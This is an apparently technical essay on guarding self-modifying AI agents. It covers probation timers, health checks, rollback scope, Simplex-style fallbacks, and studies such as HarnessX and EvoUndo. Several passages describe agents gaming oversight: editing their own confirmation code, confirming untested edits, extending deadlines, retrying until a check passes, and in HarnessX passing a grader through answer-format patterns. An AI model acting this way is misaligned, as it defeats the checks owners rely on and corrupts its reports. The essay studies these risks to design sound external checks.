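If a fault occurs at random, once an hour on average, a 15-second trial has a 0.4% chance of catching it, a ten-minute trial 15%, and a three-hour trial 95%. Any trial shorter than three hours would miss a memory leak that always crashes the gateway after three hours. In Exo, a guardian outside the editable code checks by default only that a new version builds. Krentsel and colleagues leave longer observation to future work.

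Waiting longer to confirm the new version makes it more likely that a reboot for an unrelated reason will undo the change, and the agent must postpone further changes or risk losing them too. One compromise is to stop the frequent probes after a few minutes but keep the old version ready for a day, then run a second, slower check before deleting it.

A longer trial can still provide weak evidence if it checks too little. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, a gate outside the agent controls whether a new rule for the agent's behaviour persists. When the gate cannot replay earlier cases to test the rule, it checks whether the original failure becomes less common over the next three sessions. The paper calls this materially weaker evidence than replay, partly because it cannot detect damage to other behaviour.

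The gate can also promote a rule that has no effect. When there is no record of earlier sessions, the gate sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, so one clean session out of three is enough for promotion. If the failure actually occurs in half of all sessions, independently, the gate promotes an ineffective rule with probability $1 - (1/2)^3 = 87.5\%$.

### When the new version confirms itself

A timer outside the agent protects it only if the confirmation is reliable evidence that the new version works. The older mechanisms and MOSS assign the timer and the confirmation to different parties.

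| Mechanism | What ends the trial without confirmation | What keeps the timer or counter | Who or what confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router's timed commit | Ten minutes by default, a lost session or a reboot | The router | The engineer or program that made the change |
| Erlang release | The next reboot | No timer, only a record on disk | Whoever calls `make_permanent` |
| Android update | Usually three unsuccessful starts | The bootloader | The new system |
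| MOSS | 90 seconds | The host-daemon | The host-daemon, after three passes |

On an Android phone, the new system confirms itself, which is reasonable because the manufacturer wrote the confirmation code and the phone's user did not ask for it to change. A self-modifying agent, however, may have edited its confirmation code. If the edit moves the confirmation call to the first line of the startup script, every version that reaches that line becomes permanent, including one that crashes on the second line.

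An agent can also confirm too readily even if that code is unchanged. Suppose the chat agent gets a turn after each restart with an instruction to confirm if everything works. A model that has just made an edit to satisfy its owner may well judge that the edit worked without testing it by sending a message to the family chat. Or it may find that the timer keeps undoing its edit and decide to confirm first and investigate later. An agent that controls the deadline could also keep extending it, as a NETCONF client can.

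Moving the decision to the host helps, but the evidence can still come from the new version. Two of MOSS's four checks are OpenClaw's own status commands, which a candidate version can change. A bug that made a status command always succeed would weaken that candidate's trial and every later one. Only the check that the container is running works without a response from the code being tested.

As with the router, the confirmation could be sent through the part at risk. The host program could text a short code to the owner's phone, and the owner would type it into the agent's chat for the gateway to pass back to the host program. The code would not get through if the agent had the wrong chat password or the gateway had failed to start. However, a gateway that could pass messages but had broken tools would still be confirmed. The owner also has to be awake, so for a change made at night the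 probation period would have to last until morning.

### Lost and repeated requests

A swap request can fail to arrive. If the old gateway keeps running until the host acts, as in MOSS, a lost request does little harm because the agent stays on the old version, though it may treat the swap as complete until it checks. If the gateway exits first and relies on another program to start its successor, a lost request leaves the agent down.

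OpenClaw faces this second case when a process manager other than the operating system's own controls the gateway. According to OpenClaw, the gateway writes a restart record to a database before it exits. If the write fails, the gateway restarts within its existing process instead of exiting without leaving a record. The supervising program accepts a record only if it has not expired and names the process that has just ended. It accepts and deletes the record in a single database operation, so no record can be used twice, whether by two supervisors or by the same one.

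The supervisor also has to avoid signaling false success. If it rejects the record, it should exit with an error so that its monitor can respond, because a supervisor that keeps running without a gateway looks healthy from outside. It should report a successful restart only once the new gateway holds its network port and reports that startup is complete.

OpenClaw's *Rollback and recovery* warns that an automatic updater may immediately reinstall a release that someone has just removed, and gives a setting that turns the updater off during recovery. OpenClaw can also roll back automatically when a new package fails verification after activation, but only if the old package still exists. OpenClaw warns that replacing the package directly with the npm package manager does not keep the old one.

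An agent can cause the same loop as an updater, because after a rollback it still has the owner's request to answer in the family chat and may make the same edit again. MOSS reduces this risk by sending the agent a message about the rollback. A host program could also keep a fingerprint of each rejected version and block identical ones, although it would still try a version with a trivial difference.

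### When the host process dies

The host process is ordinary software and can crash at any point in a swap. How much damage this does depends on the moment.

| When the host process dies | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|
| Before it reads the request | The old version keeps running |
| After it stops the old version but before it starts the new one | Nothing runs |
| During the probation period | The new version runs with nobody checking it |
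| After it confirms the new version but before it records it as last-known-good | The new version runs, and the next rollback may go back too far |

A service manager can restart the host process, but if the process kept the deadline only in memory, it will find a running container after the restart and cannot tell that the version is still on trial. The NETCONF designers discussed this problem in 2005, and the same remedy applies here. Before stopping the old version, the host process writes to disk that a trial has begun and which version to restore. If it finds this record when it starts, it restores the old version or begins the trial again.

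Starting over is riskier if the new version caused the crash, for example by filling the machine's disk or memory, because the crash could repeat. A limit on the number of attempts, with the count stored on disk like a boot counter, would end that loop.

The host process will also need updates and, like the gateway, it cannot start its own successor. A person or the service manager has to replace it, preferably when no new agent version is awaiting confirmation.

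## Judging whether a changed agent is healthy

A host program that decides whether to keep a new version must test whether that version works. The test may check whether the process runs, whether it responds, whether it does its task, or whether someone can still repair it. The chat agent could run without responding, respond without doing its task, or do its task after no one can repair it any longer.

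| Property | How to check it | A chat agent that passes but fails the next check |
|---|---|---|
| The process runs | Ask the operating system whether the gateway process exists | A tool call has frozen the whole gateway, so it answers nothing |
| It responds | Ask the gateway for its status | The gateway answers at once, but the agent has switched to a model that mishandles tool requests |
| It does its task | Send a request that has a known right answer | The agent answers well, but it has deleted every older version of its configuration |
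| Someone can still repair it | Make a harmless change, undo it from outside and restart | |

Heartbeats and MOSS's probes mostly test whether an agent runs and responds. To test whether it does its task, the host program could ask the agent to post a specific sentence in a test chat and then read that chat. Testing whether the agent can be repaired requires rehearsing a repair, because a missing backup causes no symptoms. For the chat agent, the rehearsal adds one restart, which takes about 40 seconds.

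An agent that works badly but can be repaired is usually in a better position than one that works well now but has lost its backups. Repairability is therefore worth checking after every change, even when there is no time to test the agent's work thoroughly.

### Checks before activation

Many faults show up before a new version does any real work. A build catches syntax errors, and tests catch errors in behaviour that somebody thought to test. A replay runs the new version on past tasks and compares the results. A proof would cover every case that a formal description of the agent includes.

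In *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026), a language model edits an agent's harness over many rounds. New code must pass a smoke test, which runs it on made-up input to see whether it raises an error. The system also checks that each part of the harness accepts the kind of data it will receive. An edit can pass both checks and still change the agent's behaviour somewhere else.

Replay can catch some of these side effects. The gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* replays up to three past failures along with its protected cases. A new rule passes if it raises its target score by at least 0.05, on a 0-to-1 scale, in at least one of the failures and doesn't lower any score by 0.05 or more in any replayed case. Language models behave differently from run to run, so a difference close to 0.05 may be due to chance. Rules that are harmless alone can conflict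 with each other, so a second check replays all the stored cases with every accepted rule in force.

How much improvement makes up for possible damage elsewhere? Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a sufficient condition. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate and $L$ the amount that improvement on failed tasks adds to the overall average score. Let $\delta$ be the largest average change that the check allows on tasks the agent already did well. Then

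$$\text{overall gain} \ge L - (1-Z)\,\delta.$$

Suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks and $\delta = 0.05$. The worst possible loss is $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$, so scores on the failed tasks must rise by more than $0.04/0.2 = 0.20$ on average. If the agent fails only 5% of its tasks, the average rise must be more than $0.0475/0.05 = 0.95$, so an edit would have to fix nearly every remaining failure. A check that assumes the worst about side effects therefore rejects almost all improvements to an already good agent. Cai and colleagues propose measuring each candidate's actual losses instead, which lets the check confirm smaller gains.

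### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes the limiting case, a program that changes itself only after it has proved that the change is beneficial. The design is theoretical. One part of the initial software works on the task, while a proof searcher generates possible changes and proofs about them. The machine makes a change when it finds a proof that

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)].$$

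Here $u$ is the expected utility (how well the machine is expected to achieve its goal), $s(t_1)$ is the machine's complete state at time $t_1$, and $Env(t_1)$ is the state of its environment. The symbol $\oplus$ sets the switch bit in $s(t_1)$ to the value shown. The machine carries out the change if the bit is 1, and keeps its present software and continues searching if it is 0.

The right-hand side includes everything the unchanged machine might do later, such as finding a better change. The proof therefore shows that changing now is better than waiting. In principle, the proof also accounts for repairability, because a change that ruined the machine's ability to correct itself would usually lower its expected utility.

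The proof is reliable only if its axioms are true. Some describe how each instruction changes the hardware's state, what the machine's software is at the start, how the environment may respond, and which results count as rewards or penalties. Others supply the rules of probability and define the utility function. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they state that stored data never decays, the machine might prove that deleting its backups frees space and does no harm. Schmidhuber acknowledges that real hardware makes errors and suggests a version whose theorems hold only with some probability.

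A wrong axiom would be especially dangerous because an approved change may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher and the code that checks proofs. Nothing outside the changed software would then remain to undo a mistake.

The machine would also reject many good changes because it could not prove they were good. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and a real machine has limited time to look for proofs. For the chat agent, the axioms would have to describe a language model on another company's servers, several chat services and the owner's family. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on benchmarks instead of proving anything about them.

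### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers can safely run some software they cannot prove correct if they have something simpler to fall back on. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. A complex controller normally runs the system. A decision module checks its commands and hands control to a simple, trusted controller when necessary.

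Sha (2008) explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs, a fast, unverified one and a slow one proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the user always gets a correct answer, though sometimes slowly.

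It is often impossible to tell whether a single steering command is correct, so the decision module checks whether the trusted controller could still recover after the command. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

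To state this formally, let $A$ be the set of admissible states, those that break no safety limit. Let $F(x,u)$ be the state that follows when the system is in state $x$ and receives command $u$, and let $b(x)$ be the trusted controller's command. A recoverable set $R$ is a subset of $A$ such that

$$x \in R \implies F(x, b(x)) \in R.$$

The decision module passes on the complex controller's command $u$ if $F(x,u)$ is in $R$, and otherwise sends $b(x)$. A system that starts in $R$ therefore stays there, whatever the complex controller does.

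Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the difference between admissible and recoverable states with a car approaching a wall. Let the car be $d$ metres from the wall and moving towards it at $v$ metres per second. If braking reduces its speed by 1 metre per second every second, it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so

$$R = \{(d,v) : 2d - v^2 \ge 0\}.$$

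A car moving at 5 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away needs 12.5 metres to stop. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable.

Suppose the complex controller always commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second per second, and the decision module checks that command once a second.

| Time | Distance and speed | State after accelerating for a second | $2d - v^2$ in that state | Command sent |
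|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m, 4 m/s | 15.5 m, 5 m/s | 6 | Accelerate |
| 1 s | 15.5 m, 5 m/s | 10 m, 6 m/s | −16 | Brake |
| 2 s | 11 m, 4 m/s | 6.5 m, 5 m/s | −12 | Brake |

Braking leaves $2d - v^2$ unchanged at 6, so the car stops where $2d = 6$, 3 metres from the wall. The decision module didn't need any information about why the complex controller commanded acceleration.

In May 2016, a similar system took over from a human controller and saved an F-16 student pilot. The pilot had passed out in a turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software that predicted a collision with the ground levelled the wings and pulled up.

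The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system. If ice halves the car's braking, the car needs 25 metres to stop from 5 metres per second and hits the wall. One precaution, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin so that the trusted controller takes over earlier. But a smaller set also causes more unnecessary takeovers. For more complicated machines, engineers often approximate the set with an ellipsoid. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), an ellipsoid takes little computation to check but is overcautious for nonlinear systems.

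The trusted controller also has to keep running. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, point out that the original design does not protect against an operating-system fault that crashes the trusted controller or the decision module. In their version, the trusted controller runs first in each cycle and puts its command in the output buffer. The complex controller then runs, and the decision module replaces the waiting command only if the new one is safe. If the complex controller or the decision module hangs, the safe command is already in the buffer. If the trusted controller does not finish within the longest time it should need, a hardware watchdog restarts the computer, which reloads all its software from read-only memory and runs the controller again before its deadline. This works only if the computer can restart fast enough for the machine it controls.

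### Why a language-model agent has no such set

The car's state is two numbers, and simple physics predicts how they change. A language-model agent's state includes its conversation, its files and whatever its actions have changed elsewhere, and no known equation predicts what it will do next. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody designing such an agent can list all the ways it may fail. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting Simplex and similar methods to these agents an open question.

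The agent also has no obvious equivalent of the brakes. A simpler agent could take over the family's chats, but it might not understand a half-finished booking. Stopping may also be harmful if the agent has cancelled one flight and not yet booked another. Once the agent has sent an email, no controller can restore the earlier state.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) avoids part of this problem by reducing the agent's history to a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. Ten facts give at most 1,024 states, few enough to work through. For each state, a program called a shield lists the actions the agent may take. In an experiment with language models, the shield blocked forbidden actions and asked the model to choose again. The run ended if the shield blocked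 a fourth action in a row.

The method treats halting as safe, which is reasonable for an agent that might delete files but not for the chat agent, because halting is the problem its owner wants to avoid. Two histories can also match on every listed fact and still differ in some way that matters.

A recoverable set is much easier to define for the agent's software alone. The chat agent is in this set as long as an intact earlier version exists, a host program can start that version, and the agent cannot alter the version or the program. Before allowing a change, the host program could check that these conditions would still hold, much as the decision module checks the car's next state. This check would block the deletion of old configuration copies, but it would not stop a harmful message.

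### A series of acceptable edits

Without a recoverable set, a gate has to judge each change by testing it, and damage can build up over changes that each pass. This happened in *HarnessX* when Claude Opus 4.6 edited the harness of a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent that had to follow a set of rules in telecom conversations. An edit could go live only if it passed the build and smoke tests and caused no regression on any task the agent had solved before. The agent tried each task twice per round, and the task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded.

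In each of rounds 2 to 6, the system accepted an edit that added another reminder to the agent's instructions. Compliance with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100% in round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. In round 7, the reviewing stage detected that all five edits had been of the same kind but approved a sixth, and compliance dropped to 80.7%. The system recovered by round 9, after a structural edit replaced the reminders.

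*HarnessX* blames the two-attempt test. An agent that succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt passes with probability $1-(1-p)^2$, so a task whose success rate falls from 90% to 70% still passes 91% of the time, down from 99%. Several edits can each make a task slightly less reliable before it fails both attempts. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because the compliance figures also come from two attempts. Some tasks had therefore already failed twice by round 6, and a comparison with round 4 would have revealed the decline before the sixth reminder.

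In a different experiment, GPT-5.4 answered 103 research questions while the system edited one harness for all of them. Its success rate peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and fell to 49.5% after 15 rounds. When the system kept several versions of the harness and sent each question to the one that had done best on similar questions, the final rate was 87.4%. All these results come from the tasks that guided the edits, so they don't show how the harnesses would do on new ones.

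*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes comparing the changed agent with a fixed earlier version on the abilities worth protecting. If each of ten edits may lose 2 points relative to the version just before it, the total loss could reach 20 points, whereas applying the same limit relative to a fixed version keeps the total to 2. The fixed version eventually becomes outdated, and replacing it requires a separate test of the new version against the old one. The losses allowed by these replacement tests can add up, but the designer can see the total.

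### A biased evaluator

The evaluator that scores the edits may also be wrong. Lonkar simulated this with 3,000 campaigns of ten proposed edits each. Each edit was equally likely to be good, raising the true score by 0.25, or harmful, lowering it by 0.10. The naive rule accepted an edit if the average improvement reported by the evaluator, minus an allowance for sampling error, was at least 0.05.

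A second rule also corrected for bias in the evaluator. It compared the evaluator with a trusted reference procedure on a separate sample to estimate how much the evaluator overestimated, then subtracted a cautious upper limit on that error. The table gives the results with 5,000 observations in each sample.

| Evaluator's bias | Apparent effect of a harmful update | Campaigns where the naive rule accepted harm | Campaigns where the corrected rule accepted harm | Good updates that the corrected rule accepted |
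|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | 2,997 | 0 | 65.7% |

A bias of 0.25 makes a harmful update look like an improvement of 0.15, well above the threshold. The three remaining campaigns probably had no harmful updates to accept. The chance that all ten updates are good is 1 in 1,024, so about three such campaigns should occur in 3,000. With 80,000 observations per sample, the naive rule still accepted a harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias.

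The corrected rule accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 observations it rejected between a quarter and a half of the good ones. With 20,000 observations it accepted all the good ones. In another test, every update was harmful and the comparison sample was unrepresentative, showing a bias of only 0.05 when the evaluator's true bias was 0.25. The rule accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns.

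Lonkar simulated invented effects and did not test a real agent. Much of the result follows from the chosen numbers, since the naive rule accepted no harmful updates at a bias of 0.10. Still, the simulations show how much data caution requires. Under Lonkar's deliberately conservative formula, reliably detecting a margin of 0.10 takes 84,564 observations per measure for the first update and 231,929 for the hundredth. If the chat agent had to collect these from 50 real messages a day, judging its first update would take more than four and a half years.

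### False alarms and missed faults

A health check can raise a false alarm, which undoes a good change, or miss a fault, which leaves a bad change in place. Making the check stricter usually reduces missed faults but causes more false alarms, as with MOSS's probes. Suppose a gate rejects an edit if any of 100 previously solved tasks now fails every attempt. The agent succeeds at each task on 90% of attempts, and attempts are independent. The table compares the chance of rejecting a harmless edit with the chance of detecting one damaged task whose success rate has dropped to 50%.

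| Attempts per task | Chance of rejecting a harmless edit | Chance that the damaged task fails every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 4 | 1% | 6% |

With one attempt per task, the gate would block nearly every edit, good or bad. With four, it would accept almost any harmless edit but would usually miss the damage. *HarnessX* uses two attempts as a compromise, though its tasks and success rates differ from those assumed here.

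False alarms can be common even when a check is accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are bad, and a check rejects 95% of bad changes and 5% of good ones. On average, it rejects 47.5 of each, so half of its rejections are mistakes. It also lets through 2.5 bad changes, and whether that is acceptable depends on what they do.

After a false alarm, the agent usually has to try again and its owner has to wait. A missed fault might cause a few clumsy replies, or it might stop the agent until the owner gets home. The check should therefore be strictest about whether the agent starts and whether someone can still repair it. Tests for these take fairly few resources and give nearly the same result each time, so strictness causes few false alarms. Scores for reply quality vary more, so a designer can accept a small apparent drop and keep the old version ready in case the drop is real.

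An agent that retries after each rejection weakens any fixed check. If a bad edit has a 5% chance of passing and the agent submits 14 similar edits, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{14} = 51\%$. Lonkar's rule counters this by dividing a fixed allowance for error among all the updates an agent ever proposes. The $j$th update gets a share proportional to $1/j^2$, which keeps the total finite however many updates there are. Later updates therefore need stronger evidence, and a rejection or rollback does not reset the count.

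### Why a faulty agent should not grade itself

An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably write a test containing the same misunderstanding. If the chat agent is wrong about which heading a setting belongs under, it may test its edit by checking that the setting is under the heading it chose. The test will pass, but the gateway still will not start. Another copy of the same model could easily make the same mistake, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

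A self-modifying agent may also have changed whatever grades it. Even an agent that doesn't intend to cheat can end up with an inflated score, because repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring edits favours those that exploit mistakes in the scoring. In *HarnessX*, one edit raised an agent's success rate on research questions from 74.8% to 79.6%. The agent solved most of the additional questions through better retrieval, but passed some by exploiting answer-format patterns that the grader accepted. This was not visible in the score alone, and the system discovered it a round later by examining records of the agent's work.

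The agent's own report is still useful, especially when it describes a problem. Suppose a healthy agent reports a problem in 1% of self-checks and a faulty one in 10%. A reported problem then multiplies the odds of a fault by ten, while a report of no problem multiplies them by $0.90/0.99$, a reduction of only about 9%. The host program could therefore let the agent reject its own new version but never approve it.

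Approval should depend on results the agent cannot write itself. For the chat agent, the host program could use its own account in a test group to send a request and compare the reply with an answer stored where the agent cannot access it. The host should change the requests from time to time, because an agent that has seen the answers could save them in its memory and pass without doing the work.

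## What a rollback restores and what it leaves behind

When a new version fails its health check, the host program puts the old one back. The set of things a rollback restores is its scope, and everything outside that scope stays as the newer version left it. Suppose the chat agent installs an update on Monday morning and the owner decides that evening to go back to the old version.

| What changed on Monday | What would restore it |
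|---|---|
| Code: a new OpenClaw package | The old package |
| Configuration: the update moved some settings to a new layout | A saved copy of the old file |
| Stored data: the database has a new format and a day of new conversations | A backup from before the update, which lacks those conversations |
| Running processes: a dashboard program started from the new package | Stopping the program and starting the old one |
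| The outside world: the family has read twelve messages from the agent | Nothing, though the agent can send corrections |

A rollback that covers only some of these rows leaves the agent with a mix of old and new parts that may never have run together. The old package worked with Sunday's database, but it may not work with the current one.

OpenClaw's *Updates and rollbacks* describes two such mixtures. In the first, the gateway is back on the old version, but a dashboard or editor started from the newer version keeps reconnecting with a protocol the old gateway cannot use. This fills the log with "protocol mismatch" errors until someone stops the newer program. In the second, the package is old but the configuration file is new. OpenClaw records in the file which version last wrote it, and an older version will not start or restart the gateway service from a file written by a newer one.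 Changing the recorded version by hand doesn't help, because the settings are still in the new layout.

### Why the new state does not reveal the old one

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the configuration contains only the number 60. The same command would have produced the same file if the earlier value had been 45 or 300.

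To put this generally, let $m$ be the change, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two different earlier states with $m(s_1) = m(s_2)$. A recovery program that sees only the new state must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. It needs a record made before the change, which Sah and colleagues call a witness, $w(s)$. Their recovery program $u$ computes

$$\hat{s} = u\big(m(s),\, w(s),\, r_m(s)\big),$$

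where $\hat{s}$ is the recovered state and $r_m(s)$ is a list of anything the change itself created. The list is necessary because some facts don't exist beforehand. If the change opens a network connection, the operating system assigns the connection's identifier only at that moment, and the recovery program needs the identifier to close it.

The witness also has to record whether the timeout setting existed before the modification. If it didn't, the correct recovery is to delete the setting. Writing in the program's default of 30 seconds would have the same effect today, but the agent would stay at 30 seconds even after a later release raised the default.

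Lists are harder to restore than single values. For example, if an agent passes each message through a chain of filters and a change inserts a new filter at the front, the recovery program has to restore the order of the chain as well as its members. If a change has several steps that affect each other, the program has to undo them in reverse order.

### Testing the recovery before accepting the change

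EvoUndo accepts a change to the harness only if recovery from it works. A language model proposes the change, a recovery program, a program that captures the witness, and a list of the parts of the harness that the change affects. A separate verifier then puts the harness in a starting state, captures the witness, makes the change, runs the recovery program and compares the result with the starting state.

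The verifier repeats this from many starting states, because a recovery program that always writes 30 would pass if the timeout had been 30 and fail from any other value. Each proposal must first succeed in all 10 development states, whose results the model can use to correct its work. It must then succeed in at least 19 of 20 similar hidden states and at least 19 of 20 hidden states that differ more, including some with unfamiliar nested settings and network ports that are already in use. The verifier also independently determines what the change affected and rejects the proposal if the model's list leaves anything out. In 300 trials with deliberately incomplete lists, it detected every omission.

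Sah and colleagues gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b 600 tasks, each requiring a modification to a harness. It produced 478 changes that did what the task required. Of these, 281 passed the recovery test and 197 failed. All 478 would have passed a test of the new ability alone. Whether a change failed the recovery test depended heavily on what the agent was changing.

| Kind of change (100 tasks each) | Useful changes | Useful changes that failed the recovery test |
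|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 96 | 0 |
| Event listeners | 100 | 9 |
| Several parts at once | 60 | 31 |
| Files and network connections | 61 | 35 |
| Tools | 85 | 47 |
| Chains of filters | 76 | 75 |

The chat agent's misplaced setting was the easiest kind of fault to undo, because restoring a saved value was enough. By contrast, almost none of the filter changes came with a working recovery program.

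The model then had up to four attempts to repair each of the 197 failures. It repaired none with any of the four styles of feedback from the verifier, and six when it started again without feedback. Most of these failures came from the limits of the small language in which the model had to write its recovery programs. The language had commands for restoring settings, prompts, tools and routing rules, but none for filters, listeners, files or connections. Sah and colleagues wrote a reference procedure that builds recovery programs by fixed rules, using information the model did not have. It could recover 48 of the 197 with the original language and 191 with a richer one. The procedure's rules could not handle the last six, which may still be recoverable.

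For 143 of the failures, gpt-oss-120b almost certainly lacked the commands it needed. For the other 48, the feedback had not included the exact locations of the errors in the recovered state. When the verifier supplied those locations, the model repaired 38 of these 48. With the richer language and the original feedback, it repaired 180 of all 197. A second open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, also did better with the richer language, but it repaired only 18 of a sample of 48 failures that required that language, while gpt-oss-120b repaired 47.

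Testing recovery programs in more states lets fewer faulty ones through but rejects more good ones. On 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues raised the number of development states from 2 to 20. The share of accepted programs that later failed a stricter test fell from 17% to zero, but the number of tasks that ended with a sound, accepted program also fell, from 149 to 105. A program that works in 96% of states has a $0.96^{20} \approx 44\%$ chance of passing all 20 tests.

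### Undoing one change and keeping the next

Restoring a whole file can erase later edits, as can the rollback of a router's timed commit. If the owner added a cousin to the list of permitted users after the agent raised its timeout, restoring the old file would lock the cousin out.

Sah and colleagues tested this on 300 tasks in which a second, legitimate change followed the first and recovery had to undo only the first.

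| Method | Second change in a different part of the harness | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore everything from a snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Save and restore only the values that the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo's recovery programs | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros follow from the rules of the test, since restoring a full snapshot always erases whatever came later. The comparison between the other two rows is more informative and unfavorable to EvoUndo, which never succeeded on a task where the simpler method failed. If a host program can copy the affected values and put them back, there is little reason to have a language model write a recovery program. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for changes where direct copying is impossible or insufficient, but they have not shown that it does better there.

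The experiments also used a modelled harness with a fixed set of parts, all of which the verifier could inspect completely. A real agent's state also includes other companies' services and processes that nobody registered, and the study covers neither. Stronger models might write better recovery programs than the two open-weight models tested, but they would still need commands that can express those programs.

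### When OpenClaw rolls back an update, and when it refuses

OpenClaw has to make a similar decision about real data. As of September 2026, its updater keeps the old package while it activates a new one, and records the format version of each database. It also keeps an exact copy of the configuration file. The new package may then move old settings to a new layout, and the updater records a fingerprint of the file that results. If the new gateway fails verification, the updater goes through these steps:

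1. It compares the databases' format versions with the recorded ones.
2. It compares the configuration file with the recorded fingerprint, to find out whether anyone has edited the file since.
3. If neither has changed, and the old package had passed verification before the update, it stops the new gateway. It restores the old package, the command that launches it, the service definition and the earlier configuration, byte for byte.
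4. It starts the old gateway and verifies it. Only then does it record the update as `rolled-back`. The update command still ends with an error, because the owner did not get the version they asked for.

If a database format has changed, the updater refuses to roll back, because the old program may be unable to read the data. But a database that the new version introduced does not block the rollback if the old package supports its format. If the updater cannot determine which formats the old package supports, it refuses to roll back.

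The updater also will not roll back if someone has edited the configuration since activation, because restoring the old file would erase the edit. Even a small edit unrelated to the fault blocks the rollback. Changes that the new package itself made to the main file do not block it, because the updater can identify those changes exactly and has the original.

The file could also change between the check and the restoration, so the updater takes the lock that OpenClaw's own configuration writers use and checks the fingerprint again while holding it. An agent that edits the file with its own script would ignore the lock and could still change the file between the second check and the restoration.

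These rules put the owner's data ahead of a quick return to service. After a refusal, the faulty new version stays installed, and OpenClaw uses a model-driven agent to try to repair it. If that fails, the travelling owner is left without an agent but keeps all their conversations. This seems the right priority for an assistant that holds years of family messages, though an agent with little stored data and urgent work might need to put a quick return to service first.

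The rules do not catch two kinds of fault. The first is incorrect data in an unchanged database format. If the new version saved every appointment under the wrong date, the format versions would still match, so a rollback would restore the old package but leave the wrong dates. The second is a failure in the agent's requests to its language model. The updater's verification checks that the service is running, is the expected version and reports itself ready, but it never calls the model. An update that broke only those requests would pass verification without triggering a rollback.

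Once a format has changed, the supported way back is to restore a full backup from before the update and run the release that wrote it. The backup has to include the configuration, every database, the agent's workspaces and its credentials. It doesn't contain the release's package, so the owner has to reinstall that separately. An ordinary update automatically preserves only the configuration, so the owner has to make the full backup beforehand.

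Copying an OpenClaw database file by hand is unsafe while the gateway is running, because recently saved changes may be in a second file that the copy would miss. OpenClaw's backup command accounts for this.

Suppose the owner makes a backup at 9:00, the agent updates at 9:05 and the fault appears at 17:00. Restoring the backup loses eight hours of conversations and memories. OpenClaw advises saving the current state first, which keeps a copy of that data on disk, although the old version may not be able to read its format.

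### When the last-known-good version is bad

As with the chat agent's configuration, a faulty version that passes its test can overwrite the last-known-good copy. This happened on a large scale in the Azure Front Door outage of October 29, 2025.

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives web traffic for other companies' sites and many of Microsoft's own services, at more than 210 locations. Its customers change their settings constantly and expect each change to take effect worldwide within 5 to 10 minutes. Microsoft rolled out changes in stages, with a health check at each stage. Each completed rollout updated the last-known-good snapshot used for automatic rollback.

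On October 29, a series of customer changes passed through two versions of Microsoft's control software, which together produced incompatible data. The changes themselves were valid, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a customer's summary of Microsoft's findings. Servers loaded the data and reported that they were healthy. Later, a clean-up task on each server tried to free the memory that the previous configuration had used. A bug in how the software counted references to that memory crashed the server's master process, which took down everything else that handled traffic there.

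By then the rollout had finished. Microsoft's own review, *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), confirms that the bad configuration had passed every health check and had "also updated" the last-known-good snapshot.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:41 | Connections begin to fail |
| 17:30 | Microsoft blocks all further configuration changes |
| 17:40 | Microsoft starts deploying a "last known good" configuration |
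| 18:30 | Service starts to improve |
| 18:45 | Engineers begin recovering servers manually and shifting traffic to healthy locations |
| 00:05 | Microsoft confirms that the outage is over for customers |

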